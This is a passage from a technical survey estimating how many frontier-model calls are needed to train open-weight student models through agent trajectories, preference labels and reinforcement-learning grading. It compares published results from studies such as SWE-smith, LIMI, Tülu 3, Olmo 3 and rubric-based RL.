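| 7,400 | 44.0 | $679 |
| 16,000 | 46.6 | $1,469 |

The first 400 trajectories added 9 points, or one point per 44 trajectories. Going from 7,400 to 16,000 trajectories added 2.6 points, or one point per 3,300. From 400 to 16,000, each doubling added about 2.5 points.

Shen and colleagues fit a curve to these results that levels off at about 70%, but they warn that it extends far beyond their data. There is also reason to doubt the 70% level because the teacher itself scored only 50.5% under the same conditions, and they report that the student's gains from this teacher were already fading at the largest sizes.

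With GLM-4.6, a stronger teacher, the student reached 49.5%. It was trained on the second run from 25,224 of 36,000 generated pairs. At 35 calls per run, the 72,000 runs come to about 2.5 million calls, or 100 per training example. A developer who also trained on first runs could need less than half as many calls, since a student trained on a mixed set of the same size scored 49.0%.

They also found that filtering by r made no significant difference, but they ran each setting only three times, too few to detect a small effect. If checking matters as little here as it did for reasoning traces, each kept trajectory could take far fewer calls. But on SWE-smith, Yang and colleagues found that students trained only on successful attempts did better than students trained on a random sample. Perhaps a failed attempt to fix a definite bug is a worse example than an imperfect match to a vague request.

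### A hundred thousand trajectories for broader skills

In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 trajectories from GLM-4.7, another open-weight model, to make one agent that could do many kinds of work. Qwen3-32B's average score over seven benchmarks rose from 22.8% to 44.8%. The benchmarks include finance, medical records and general research as well as programming.

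The researchers first expanded the dataset from 31,600 trajectories to 100,000 by having the teacher make more attempts at the same tasks, but scores stayed flat within the margin of error. They then had a model rewrite 997 questions from one of their four sources into more than 21,000 versions. With the new versions included, the same increase in size added 7.7 points on a sample of SWE-bench Verified and 5.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks. Adding more sources did not reliably help.

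Raoof and colleagues also compared five teachers by training a smaller student on 10,000 trajectories from each. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five on these benchmarks but the worst teacher. Its student scored 3.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, while GLM-4.7's scored 8.6%.

Hidden reasoning might explain this. When Shen and colleagues removed the reasoning from 4,200 GLM-4.5-Air trajectories, leaving only the actions, the student's score fell from 41.0% to 23.0%, slightly below its score with no training. An outsider who can't see a proprietary model's full reasoning may therefore get less from each trajectory. But such trajectories can still be useful. Qwen3-32B scored 48.5% after training on about 5,300 trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4, when Shen and colleagues allowed it 64,000 tokens per task.

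### How far to trust SWE-bench Verified

| Training set | Teacher | Trajectories | Student | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 491 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.0 | 20.6 |
| SWE-smith | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5,016 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 6.8 | 40.2 |
| SERA | GLM-4.6 | 25,224 | Qwen3-32B | 24.4 | 49.5 |
| OpenThoughts-Agent | GLM-4.7 | 100,000 | Qwen3-32B | 29.1 | 54.0 |

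SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good measure of what the best models can do. The research group Epoch AI says on its page about the benchmark (September 2026) that OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

Comparing one student before and after training is safer than comparing its score with another model's, because the student had the same chance to see the problems in both cases. Training could still make it better at recalling a solution it had seen, though. Scores also depend on the setup, as the two different starting scores for Qwen3-32B show. Shen and colleagues say that with three runs per model, differences below 2 or 3 points may be noise.

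The benchmark is also narrow. All of its problems are in Python, and 231 of the 500 come from one project, the web framework Django. Yang and colleagues tested their student on 300 problems in nine other languages, where it scored 8.4%. The untrained model had scored 6.5%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 43%.

### Seventy-eight demonstrations

The smallest number comes from *LIMI* ("Less is More for Agency"), in which Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) claim that 78 well-chosen demonstrations are enough for strong agent skills and that careful selection matters more than quantity.

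They took 60 requests from the real work of developers and researchers. They then had GPT-5 turn code changes from 100 popular GitHub projects into several thousand more requests, and chose the 18 most suitable. Four PhD students worked through all 78 with GPT-5, giving feedback along the way, and repeated each one until it succeeded. The paper doesn't report how many attempts they discarded, so we can't count the calls to GPT-5.

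The demonstrations average 42,400 tokens each. Together they contain about 3.3 million tokens, more than four times as much text as LIMA's 1,000 examples.

Xiao and colleagues used them to train GLM-4.5, an open-weight model with 355 billion parameters, and tested it on AgencyBench.

| Model | Training examples added | AgencyBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0 | 11.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 | 24.1 |
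| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 27.5 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0 | 45.1 |
| GLM-4.5, other coding set | 10,000 | 47.8 |
| GLM-4.5, web-browsing set | 7,610 | 36.7 |
| GLM-4.5, LIMI | 78 | 73.5 |

A gain of 28 points from 78 examples is remarkable, but it was measured on AgencyBench, the group's own benchmark, which has only ten tasks, each with several parts. The tasks cover the same two areas as the training requests, software development and research. The paper's example of a training request is to build a version of the board game Gomoku in five stages, and one of the ten test tasks is also to build a Gomoku game. Many of the research requests come from the group's own papers, and at least one test task seems to as well. The training requests and test tasks are unusually similar, though this doesn't show that test tasks were in the training set.

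LIMI's gain over GLM-4.5 is much smaller on the seven outside tests than on AgencyBench. On those seven, LIMI averages 45.6% and GLM-4.5 averages 42.1%. Xiao and colleagues report averages of 57.2% and 43.0% on what they call generalization benchmarks, but those averages include AgencyBench.

Those scores come from runs in SII CLI, the command-line program the group had also used to collect the demonstrations. Without it, LIMI scored 50.0% on the outside tests and GLM-4.5 scored 48.7%. Both models did worse with the program, but the score of GLM-4.5, which hadn't been trained on the demonstrations, dropped more. Much of what LIMI learned may therefore be how to work in that program.

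The comparison with larger datasets is weak for a related reason. Training on the web-browsing set made GLM-4.5 worse, which suggests that the set was a poor match for the test. The result is therefore little evidence of how 10,000 demonstrations like LIMI's would have done.

LIMI also depends on a strong student model. Z.ai had already trained GLM-4.5 extensively for agent work. The smaller GLM-4.5-Air rose from 17.0% to 34.3% with the same 78 demonstrations, still below GLM-4.5's score without them.

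### Bringing out an ability or teaching one

A few hundred trajectories mostly bring out what a student model can already do. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could write code before this training, but it often got stuck. It repeated the same action three times in a row in 29.4% of its attempts at SWE-bench Verified, and training on SWE-Gym's 491 trajectories reduced that to 23.8%. The trained model solved 20.6% of the problems on one attempt and 42.8% at least once in 16 attempts, so it could solve many problems that it didn't solve reliably. The 491 trajectories are too few to have taught it the programming those solutions required.

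A student that already works well as an agent has less to gain from the same data. When Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 4,776 of SWE-smith's trajectories, it scored 25.3%, barely above its starting score of 24.4%. They suspect that SWE-smith's developers had unintentionally tuned their method to the older Qwen model. The newer model may also have already had the habits that these trajectories teach. Training it on the same number of SERA trajectories from the same teacher brought it to 30.0%, so it could still improve with different demonstrations.

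Broader skills take more data and more varied data. Yang and colleagues fixed the number of trajectories at 700 and found that a student's score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of projects the trajectories came from. In Raoof and colleagues' comparison, a Qwen3-32B model that another team had trained on 25,000 trajectories scored 49.4% on SWE-bench Verified but only 9.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the model without that training scored 7.5%. Agent data alone may not be enough. *ZGCM-1* reports that training only on trajectories made its model worse at following the required formats and instructions, and that mixing in general examples produced much better agents.

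None of these studies isolates the effect of task length on how many trajectories a student needs, but its effect on the teacher's work is easy to estimate. If a run has n exchanges that each add s tokens, and the teacher succeeds with probability p, each kept trajectory requires about

n ÷ p exchanges and s × n² ÷ 2p input tokens

Doubling the length of a task thus doubles the exchanges and quadruples the input, and the teacher will probably also succeed less often. In SWE-smith, Claude solved 58.6% of easy tasks and 17.0% of hard ones, so solving a hard task took more than three times as many attempts as solving an easy one. A small student scored between 10.8% and 13.6% whichever difficulty it was trained on, so the harder tasks weren't clearly better training data for it. A developer with few calls could therefore start with easy tasks, although a stronger student might need the hard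 ones.

The clearest case of teaching a model something new is teaching it a specific codebase. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 8,000 trajectories from Django alone, and it scored 52.2% on the benchmark's Django problems, about the same as its teacher (51.2%). It scored lower when trained on 16,000 trajectories from other projects.

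## How many preference labels are needed, and can they be collected once?

To produce a preference label, a frontier model only has to compare answers, which cheaper models can write. Well-known open recipes train on about 60,000 to 330,000 pairs of answers, and their developers mostly collected the labels before preference training began.

One batch of labels can support a lot of student training if the developer uses it to build a reward model. But the reward model becomes less reliable as the student changes, so a developer who trains against it for a long time may need fresh labels.

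### Training on pairs

The older method first trains a reward model r to score the preferred answer y₊ to a prompt x above the other answer y₋, by minimising −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)). The developer then trains the student with RL to increase its scores from r, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip both the reward model and the RL. Their method, DPO, trains the student on each pair by minimising

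L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x)] )

Here π(y | x) is the probability the student assigns to answer y given prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the student from before this stage. The positive constant β sets how strongly training keeps the student close to the reference model, and σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

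The formula comes from a known solution to the RL problem. For any reward r, the student that best balances reward against distance from the reference model is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) ÷ Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The student's own probabilities can therefore take the place of a reward model's scores.

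Each DPO update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with larger changes for pairs that the student ranks wrongly. The student writes no new answers during this training, so it needs no new labels.

### UltraFeedback and Zephyr

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the dataset that later ones used as a template. The researchers took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and collected answers to each from four models chosen at random from a pool of 17, 14 of which were open-weight. GPT-4 then scored the 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The researchers put all four answers to a prompt in one request so that GPT-4 would judge them by the same standard, and asked it to explain its scores.

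If GPT-4 scored each of the four qualities in a separate request, the scoring took about 256,000 requests. GPT-4 also wrote a separate critique of every answer, which took about 256,000 more, but a developer who only wants preference labels can skip the critiques.

Four scored answers to a prompt make six pairs, so 63,967 prompts give up to 383,802 pairs. Cui and colleagues count 340,025, presumably because they left out ties. Developers can therefore collect more pairs than the number of requests they make.

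Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used only one pair per prompt in *Zephyr*, matching the answer with the highest average score against one of the other three, chosen at random. They first fine-tuned their student, the open-weight model Mistral 7B, on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5. After DPO, it scored 7.34 on MT-Bench. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which is ten times the size and was trained with a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86.

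Tunstall and colleagues also compared different uses of the same data:

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 |
| SFT on dialogues | 6.64 |
| SFT on dialogues, then SFT on UltraFeedback's best answers | 6.19 |
| SFT on dialogues, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 |

Training the student to prefer the best answers over worse ones helped, while training it to imitate the best answers didn't. DPO also required a student that could already hold a conversation. GPT-4 supplied the labels and graded the test, so some of the gain may reflect its scoring preferences. Zephyr remained much weaker than proprietary models in mathematics and coding.

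Tunstall and colleagues bought no labels for preference training because UltraFeedback was already public. A limit on their access to GPT-4 would not have affected that training.

### AI labels compared with human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested how much a developer loses by replacing human labels with a model's. They had Google's PaLM 2 L label pairs that people had already compared: about 92,000 pairs of summaries and more than 40,000 pairs for each of two dialogue tasks. For each kind of label, they trained a reward model and used it to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model with RL. People then judged the results.

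| Measure | Before RL (%) | Human labels (%) | AI labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the one from before RL | | 73 | 71 |
| Helpful reply preferred to the one from before RL | | 64 | 63 |
| Reply judged harmless | 64 | 76 | 88 |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. When raters compared the two trained models directly, they had no clear favorite. Part of the gain over the starting model came from longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the summary win rates to 61% with human labels and 59% with AI labels.

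Lee and colleagues estimated that a label costs $0.06 with GPT-4 and $0.67 with a human annotator. The GPT-4 figure uses 2023 prices and covers two requests, each with 830 tokens of input and 61 of output. The second request reverses the order of the answers because models tend to favor one position. PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times in 18% of cases. At these rates, labeling the 92,000 summary pairs would take about 184,000 requests and $5,500 with GPT-4, compared with $62,000 for human labels.

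The price gap has since widened. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook with prices updated for 2026, says a human label costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a label from a frontier model costs less than a cent. It notes that human labels are noisier but less biased, and predicts that large operations will end up using both.

The labeller doesn't have to be a frontier model either. Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with a labeller the same size as the student. This labeller agreed with human labels only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 L. Raters still preferred the trained student's summaries 68% of the time, and the difference from the 71% with PaLM 2 L was again not statistically significant. But summaries are easy to judge, and a small labeller may do much worse on a long proof or program.

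### Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

*Tulu 3* (2024) updated the UltraFeedback method and used several times as many prompts. Its final sets have 271,409 preference pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model. For most prompts, four models wrote answers and GPT-4o scored them on the same four qualities. If the developers also used one request per quality to score all four answers, the smaller set took about 1 million requests and the larger one about 1.3 million.

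Their experiments with dataset size suggest that a developer should use those requests for new prompts. Scores rose as they added pairs with different prompts. But when they expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by pairing more of the existing answers, the average score hardly changed, and the school mathematics score fell slightly. The additional pairs required no further requests, since GPT-4 had already scored those answers, but they added little information.

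The developers also compared five judges on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. A student trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 57.3 across the benchmarks, compared with 57.2 for labels from Llama 3.1 405B and 56.6 for labels from the 70-billion-parameter Llama. They chose GPT-4o because it was convenient, fast and cheap, so losing access to it would have reduced quality only slightly.

Including answers from the student itself improved the results. A public preference set uses answers from other models, so it is not quite as good as one built for a particular student.

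A year later, the same institute stopped using a judge for much of the process. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a preference set of 200,000 pairs for the reasoning version of the model. For each prompt, the developers took the preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a much smaller model. They assumed that the larger model's answer was better. Both models are open-weight, so this required no calls to a frontier model.

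The idea comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which argues that the difference in quality between the two answers matters more than how good either one is. Olmo 3's developers had found that further SFT on Qwen3 32B's reasoning traces made their model worse, but pairing the same kind of traces with bad ones for DPO made it better. In the 7-billion-parameter version, DPO raised the score on the 2025 AIME from 57.6% to 62.7% and on LiveCodeBench from 67.8% to 75.1%, though it slightly lowered the score on a test of following precise instructions.

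The developers used 259,922 prompts for the version that answers without long reasoning, and combined such pairs with others that GPT-4.1 had judged. The two kinds of data complemented each other. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 in the older pipeline and updating the models that wrote the answers had brought no gain alone.

| Preference set | Pairs used | Judge | Estimated requests to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
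| UltraFeedback, as used for Zephyr | about 64,000 | GPT-4 | 256,000 |
| Lee and colleagues, summaries | about 92,000 | PaLM 2 L | 184,000 |
| Tülu 3, 8B | 271,409 | GPT-4o | 1 million |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 334,302 | GPT-4o | 1.3 million |
| Olmo 3, reasoning version | 200,000 | None | 0 |
| Olmo 3, version without long reasoning | about 260,000 | GPT-4.1 for some pairs | Unknown |

Pairs without a judge don't work equally well for every student. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on pairs from five combinations of a stronger and a weaker model. On average, they raised its score across seven benchmarks by 0.55 points, and the combination used for Olmo 3 raised it by only 0.17. A preference set from the OLMo 2 project, with answers from many models and a model as judge, raised it by 3.18. The advantage may come from the variety of answers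 as much as from the judge. The student was also very small, and its developers had already post-trained it.

### How far can the number fall?

Several studies find that a selected part of a preference set works as well as the whole. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects difficult pairs using the gap between the two answers' implied DPO rewards, β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. Students trained on the selected pairs beat those trained on the full set in 88% of comparisons, and reward models trained on the selected pairs often performed about as well as those trained on the full set. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) combines parts of several public sets into a smaller mixture that outperforms larger individual sets.

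As with instruction data, this selection happens after the pairs are labeled. The first study chose from datasets in which every pair already had a label, and the second annotated the existing sets before choosing from them. Both methods reduce training time but not the number of labels that have to be collected.

A developer could try to select pairs earlier, before paying for labels. The size of the gap between two answers' implied rewards doesn't depend on which answer the judge prefers, so the developer could use a student trained on a first batch of labels to find the pairs with the smallest gaps in the next batch, and have only those labeled. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a similar kind of active selection in online DPO, where the student generates new answers during training. Choosing pairs at random worked about as well.

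So the simplest way to save requests may be to buy fewer labels and accept a slightly worse student. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimated how much this costs. They had a 70-billion-parameter reward model stand in for the human judge and label up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They trained much smaller reward models on those labels, then measured how much better the answers became, by the large model's standard, when they optimised for the small models' scores. The gain followed

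gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

where M is the number of labelled pairs and K measures how far optimisation moves the student from its starting point. (K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability.) The fit was close, explaining 97 to 99% of the variation.

When K isn't the limit, the returns to more labels diminish quickly. Going from 10,000 labels to 100,000 multiplies the gain by √(5/4), an increase of 12%. Taken literally, the rule implies that 1,000 labels give 74% of the gain from 300,000, and 10,000 give 85%.

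Those percentages are probably too high for a general assistant. In the theory behind the rule, the logarithm is taken of pM, where M is the number of labels and p is the share of labelled answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If only one in a hundred is relevant, 1,000 labels give about 54% of the gain from 300,000. The experiment also drew all its pairs from the same 1,000 prompts, and Tülu 3's results suggest that new prompts help more than further comparisons on old ones.

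*Olmo 3* gives another reason not to use every available pair. Its developers found that stopping early was important in preference training, so they treated dataset size as a setting to tune.

### One batch of labels, many scores

Developers can reuse a batch of labels many more times with a reward model than with DPO. Cui and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model, UltraRM, on UltraFeedback and several sets of human preferences. They then used it to train a chat model with RL for 80 rounds of 512 answers each. UltraRM scored all 40,960 answers without further requests to GPT-4. The chat model's average win rate against two older OpenAI models, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 52.9% to 69.7%.

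Other projects scored far more answers this way. In one experiment, Tülu 3's developers trained a reward model once and set up RL runs in which it would score 300,000 answers. The results were about as good as DPO's, or slightly worse, and training took 28 hours on two machines, compared with 4 hours on one machine for DPO. The developers used DPO for most of their preference training because it needed less computing time, not because labels were scarce.

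In Lee and colleagues' summary experiment, the student went through about 117,000 posts eight times. If it wrote one summary of each post per pass, the reward model scored about 930,000 summaries, or ten for every label. The researchers point out that the labelling model labels the data once and isn't used during RL, so even a very large and expensive one can be affordable.

### When the reward model goes out of date

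The reward model learns from answers that the student, or other models, wrote before RL began. As RL changes the student, its answers become less like those examples. The reward model then makes more mistakes, and RL makes them worse by favoring answers that the reward model overrates.

Labelling more of the old answers doesn't solve this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that RL may fail to reach the best student even with unlimited labels. A reward model of limited size can't fit every possible answer, so training finds the best fit for the answers it was shown. When the student starts writing different answers, a different fit would be better.

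Lee and colleagues measured how much quality is lost by training a student against a reward model instead of having the labelling model score each new summary directly. They trained one student each way, using the same labelling model. Raters preferred the directly scored student's summaries 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length.

That difference combines the loss from copying the labeller's judgement into a reward model with the decline during training. The copying probably wasn't the main problem, since a reward model trained on this labeller's judgements matched human preferences on 66.4% of held-out pairs, while the labeller itself matched them on 62.7% of a different sample. However, the two students' graders also used different methods, as the direct one scored summaries from 1 to 10 instead of comparing two.

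Aouad and colleagues' rule limits how far training should move the student, rather than the number of training steps. With M labels, optimisation is worthwhile up to a distance K of roughly log M, and going further risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Moving the student twice as far therefore requires squaring the number of labels, for example from 1,000 to 1 million, so collecting one enormous batch is a poor way to prepare for a long RL run.

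The rule assumes that the developer picks all the pairs without knowing their quality. Collecting labels in rounds avoids that restriction, because the later pairs come from a student that has already improved. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes the usual cycle: collect preferences on the current student's answers, train the reward model, optimise the student against it, and repeat. How often the cycle must be repeated depends on how far each round moves the student, so a fixed number of steps between rounds would not suit every run.

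Some of the decline can perhaps be reversed without new labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) keeps the original preference labels but repeatedly adapts the reward model to the student's latest answers. In its experiments, this sped up training and gave better results on new prompts than leaving the reward model unchanged.

Even with refreshed labels, a developer can use far fewer requests than with live grading. In Lee and colleagues' summary experiment, one full set of labels took about 184,000 requests, while grading every summary directly would have taken about 930,000. The developer could therefore collect about five sets of that size before using as many requests as live grading. Refreshing labels gives the developer less freedom over timing, because nobody can label the student's later answers months in advance. But the developer can pause between rounds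 while a batch is labeled, or avoid the wait by using an open-weight judge.

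## How many calls does reinforcement learning need from a frontier model?

RL can take anywhere from zero to tens of millions of frontier-model calls. The number depends mainly on whether the frontier model only writes tasks, tests or rubrics before training, or also grades the student's answers throughout the run.

### Tests that a program can run

Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ACECODER*, built a set of programming problems in the first way. They took 124,006 questions from public datasets and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one more clearly and propose about 20 tests for it. GPT-4o-mini never ran the tests, and many were wrong, so the researchers had an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, write a program for each question and removed every test that its program failed. After they also dropped questions with fewer than five remaining tests, they had 87,149 questions and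 1.38 million tests.

If a single request produced both the question and its tests, building the set took 124,006 requests to GPT-4o-mini, or 1.4 for each question kept. The filter also removes correct tests whenever Qwen's program is wrong, which probably happens most often on hard questions, but it needs no calls to a proprietary model.

For RL, the researchers used a harder quarter of the set, about 21,800 questions, and the student wrote eight programs for each, or about 174,000 programs in one pass. Running each program against 16 tests takes nearly 2.8 million checks, none of which needs GPT-4o-mini. Zeng and colleagues report that 80 training steps improved a pretrained 7-billion-parameter coding model by more than 25% on one programming benchmark and 6% on another. Two students that could already follow instructions gained only 2.1 and 0.7 points on average, so part of the larger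 gain may have come from learning to answer in the right form.

The tests don't depend on the student, so the researchers could train six models from the same questions. SWE-smith's tasks can be reused in the same way.

### Why one task can support thousands of attempts

In SFT, an example answer gives the student the same target every time, so the student soon has little left to learn from it. In reinforcement learning, a test can grade any answer the student gives, so the student can keep learning from the same task as its answers change.

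Most of the studies below use an RL method called GRPO, in which the student writes a group of G answers to one prompt. If answer i gets the score rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If every answer in the group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the student learns nothing from the group.

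Suppose the test only passes or fails an answer, and the student passes with probability p. The chance that a group contains both passes and failures is

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

With eight answers, the chance of getting both passes and failures is 99% when the pass rate p is 50%, 34% when p is 95%, and 8% when p is 99%. The student can therefore keep learning from a task until it passes almost every time. It learns just as little from a task it almost always fails, since the chance of a mix is also 8% when p is 1%.

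Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, took this into account when they built a set of 8,000 questions with rubrics. They kept only questions that the untrained student passed 20 to 50% of the time. Without this filter, the trained student scored 6.8 points lower on ArenaHard, a test of difficult chat requests.

### One problem and two million attempts

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) trained a student model on a single mathematics problem. Each batch contained 128 copies of the problem, and the student answered each copy eight times, for 1,024 attempts per step. A run of 2,000 steps therefore took about 2 million attempts, each scored by comparing its final answer with the known one.

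The student was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model pretrained for mathematics.

| Training problems | MATH500 (%) | Average of six mathematics tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| 1 | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| 2 | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| 1,209 | 73.6 | 35.9 |

The student got the training problem right almost every time within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising long after that. Wang and colleagues added a training term that rewards varied word choices, and the later gains were smaller without it. The student overfit only after more than a million attempts, mixing correct calculations on the training problem with unreadable text in several languages. Its answers to test questions still stayed readable and mostly accurate.

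Much of the gain has little to do with the problem's solution. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward for correct answers and kept only the term for variety, the MATH500 score rose to 63.4% within 20 steps. In a separate run, they replaced the right answer with 929725, which the student never produced, and the score reached 64.4%. With the original answer, it reached 74.8%, so roughly 27 of the 39 points gained did not require rewarding correct answers. They suspect that the student was mostly learning to present its answers in a form the grading program could read, and they find that this explains a similarly large part of the gain from the full set of 1,209 problems.

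The gains also depend on the student. Contamination may have inflated this student's MATH500 scores, like those of other Qwen2.5 models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained much less, going from an average of 17.5% to 19.0% with one problem and 19.8% with 1,209. More problems clearly helped a small model that had already learned to reason at length because DeepSeek had distilled it from R1. It went from 37.4% to 44.3% with one problem and 49.1% with 1,209.

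To find the problem, Wang and colleagues first trained on all 1,209 problems for 500 steps and ranked them by how much the student's accuracy on each one varied. The ranking was less important than it sounds, since two problems from near the bottom still raised the student's MATH500 accuracy above 71%. The 1,209 problems came from a public collection of about 40,000, whose developers had used one of Google's Gemini models to extract the answers.

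The experiment is good evidence that the number of attempts hardly limits how few tasks a developer can get by with, but weak evidence that one task can teach a student something new. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the idea to an artificial problem that combines several sciences. It reports better results than training on larger datasets across a range of reasoning tests, including gains in physics, chemistry and biology. These results fit the elicitation view well, because a single problem can't contain the knowledge that those tests require.

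### When the frontier model grades every answer

A program can't check a piece of medical advice or a legal argument. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how rubrics extend RL to such tasks, by replacing one vague judgement of quality with many small ones. If the model that applies the rubric is behind an interface, the number of calls is

calls = steps × prompts per step × answers per prompt × separate grades per answer

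A run of 500 steps with 256 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt takes

500 × 256 × 16 = 2,048,000 calls

if each answer gets one grade. With ten criteria and a separate call for each, it takes 20.48 million. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude for this kind of grading.

The developer has several ways to reduce the number:

| Grading method | Calls |
|---|---|
| Ten criteria, one call for each | 20,480,000 |
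| All ten criteria in one call | 2,048,000 |
| All criteria in one call, for 4 of the 16 answers | 512,000 |
| All 16 answers to a prompt in one call | 128,000 |
| A local judge, with the frontier model checking 5% of its grades | 102,400 |

Grading all the criteria in one call is the easiest way to reduce the number of calls, and it may not lower quality. Zhang and colleagues grade each criterion in a separate call so that one verdict doesn't influence the next. But Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tried both methods and got their best results overall by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10.

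Grading only 4 of the 16 answers reduces calls, but the student can't learn from the 12 without scores, so the developer might as well generate only four. Combining 16 answers in one call keeps all the scores, but the frontier model still has to read all the text, so this helps far more against a cap on requests than against a cap on tokens. The frontier model may also grade less reliably when it has so much to read at once. Using a local judge and having the frontier model check a sample of its grades saves the most, but only if the local judge is good enough to do most of the grading.

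### Volumes and gains in published runs

Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o to write rubrics for 20,166 medical questions and o3-mini to write them for 20,625 scientific ones. That is about 41,000 requests if each rubric took one. The rubrics had an average of 7.5 criteria. During RL, a smaller proprietary model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers of the student, Qwen2.5-7B. The student wrote 16 answers per prompt over 300 steps, with a batch size of 96.

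If the batch size counts prompts, GPT-4o-mini graded 460,800 answers in each run, and grading every criterion separately would have taken about 3.5 million calls. If the batch size counts answers, GPT-4o-mini graded only 28,800 per run. It seems more likely to count prompts, because otherwise the student would have seen less than a tenth of the questions.

In a separate experiment, Gunjal and colleagues used about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and tested the student on 1,000 others.

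| Training method | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| RL, judge gives a score from 1 to 10 without a rubric | 23.9 |
| RL, judge compares the answer with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| RL, judge uses a rubric written by a person | 34.8 |
| RL, judge uses a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

Live grading with a rubric thus beat the one-off method by 15.5 points. However, GPT-4o-mini also graded the test in the paper's main comparisons, so some of the student's gain may come from learning that judge's preferences rather than from better medical answers. *Autorubric* (2026) suggests how large this effect could be. Its student gained 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the judge from training, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the test, and 0.023 when GPT-5.4-mini did. The second judge graded newly generated answers to only 81 prompts, so chance could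 explain some of the difference.

*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the frontier model for even more work. For each mathematics problem, GPT-5.2-chat wrote four answers, compared them with eight from the student, Qwen3-4B, and wrote a rubric of 4 to 12 criteria aimed at the student's mistakes. It then used one call per student answer to check all the criteria, without being told which model had written the answer.

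The run had 531 steps of 32 problems each and required about 221,000 calls: 68,000 teacher answers, 17,000 rubrics and 136,000 grading calls. The developer could collect the teacher answers in advance, but could make the other 153,000 calls only after the student had answered. Hong and colleagues estimate that all the calls in a full run cost about $1,500.

They repeated the experiment with an open-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, as teacher and judge, and compared their method with other ways of learning from that model. The last column is the average over four mathematics contests.

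| Method | What the teacher has to provide | AIME 2024 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 24.2 | 15.6 |
| SFT on the teacher's answers | Text, once | 26.7 | 17.3 |
| Feedback on every token | Probabilities, throughout | 47.9 | 32.8 |
| Rubrics and grades | Text, throughout | 63.3 | 45.9 |

The gap of almost 29 points between SFT and live grading probably overstates what live grading adds. These scores are for Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode off. With reasoning on, it already scored 70.4% on the 2024 AIME, and training with GPT-5.2-chat's rubrics raised that to only 75.4%. Much of the larger gain may therefore come from getting the student to reason at length, which it could already do. SFT on long reasoning traces might have produced some of the same gain with far fewer calls. The problems also have known answers, which a program could have checked without any frontier-model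 calls, but the main comparisons don't include ordinary RL that rewards correct answers.
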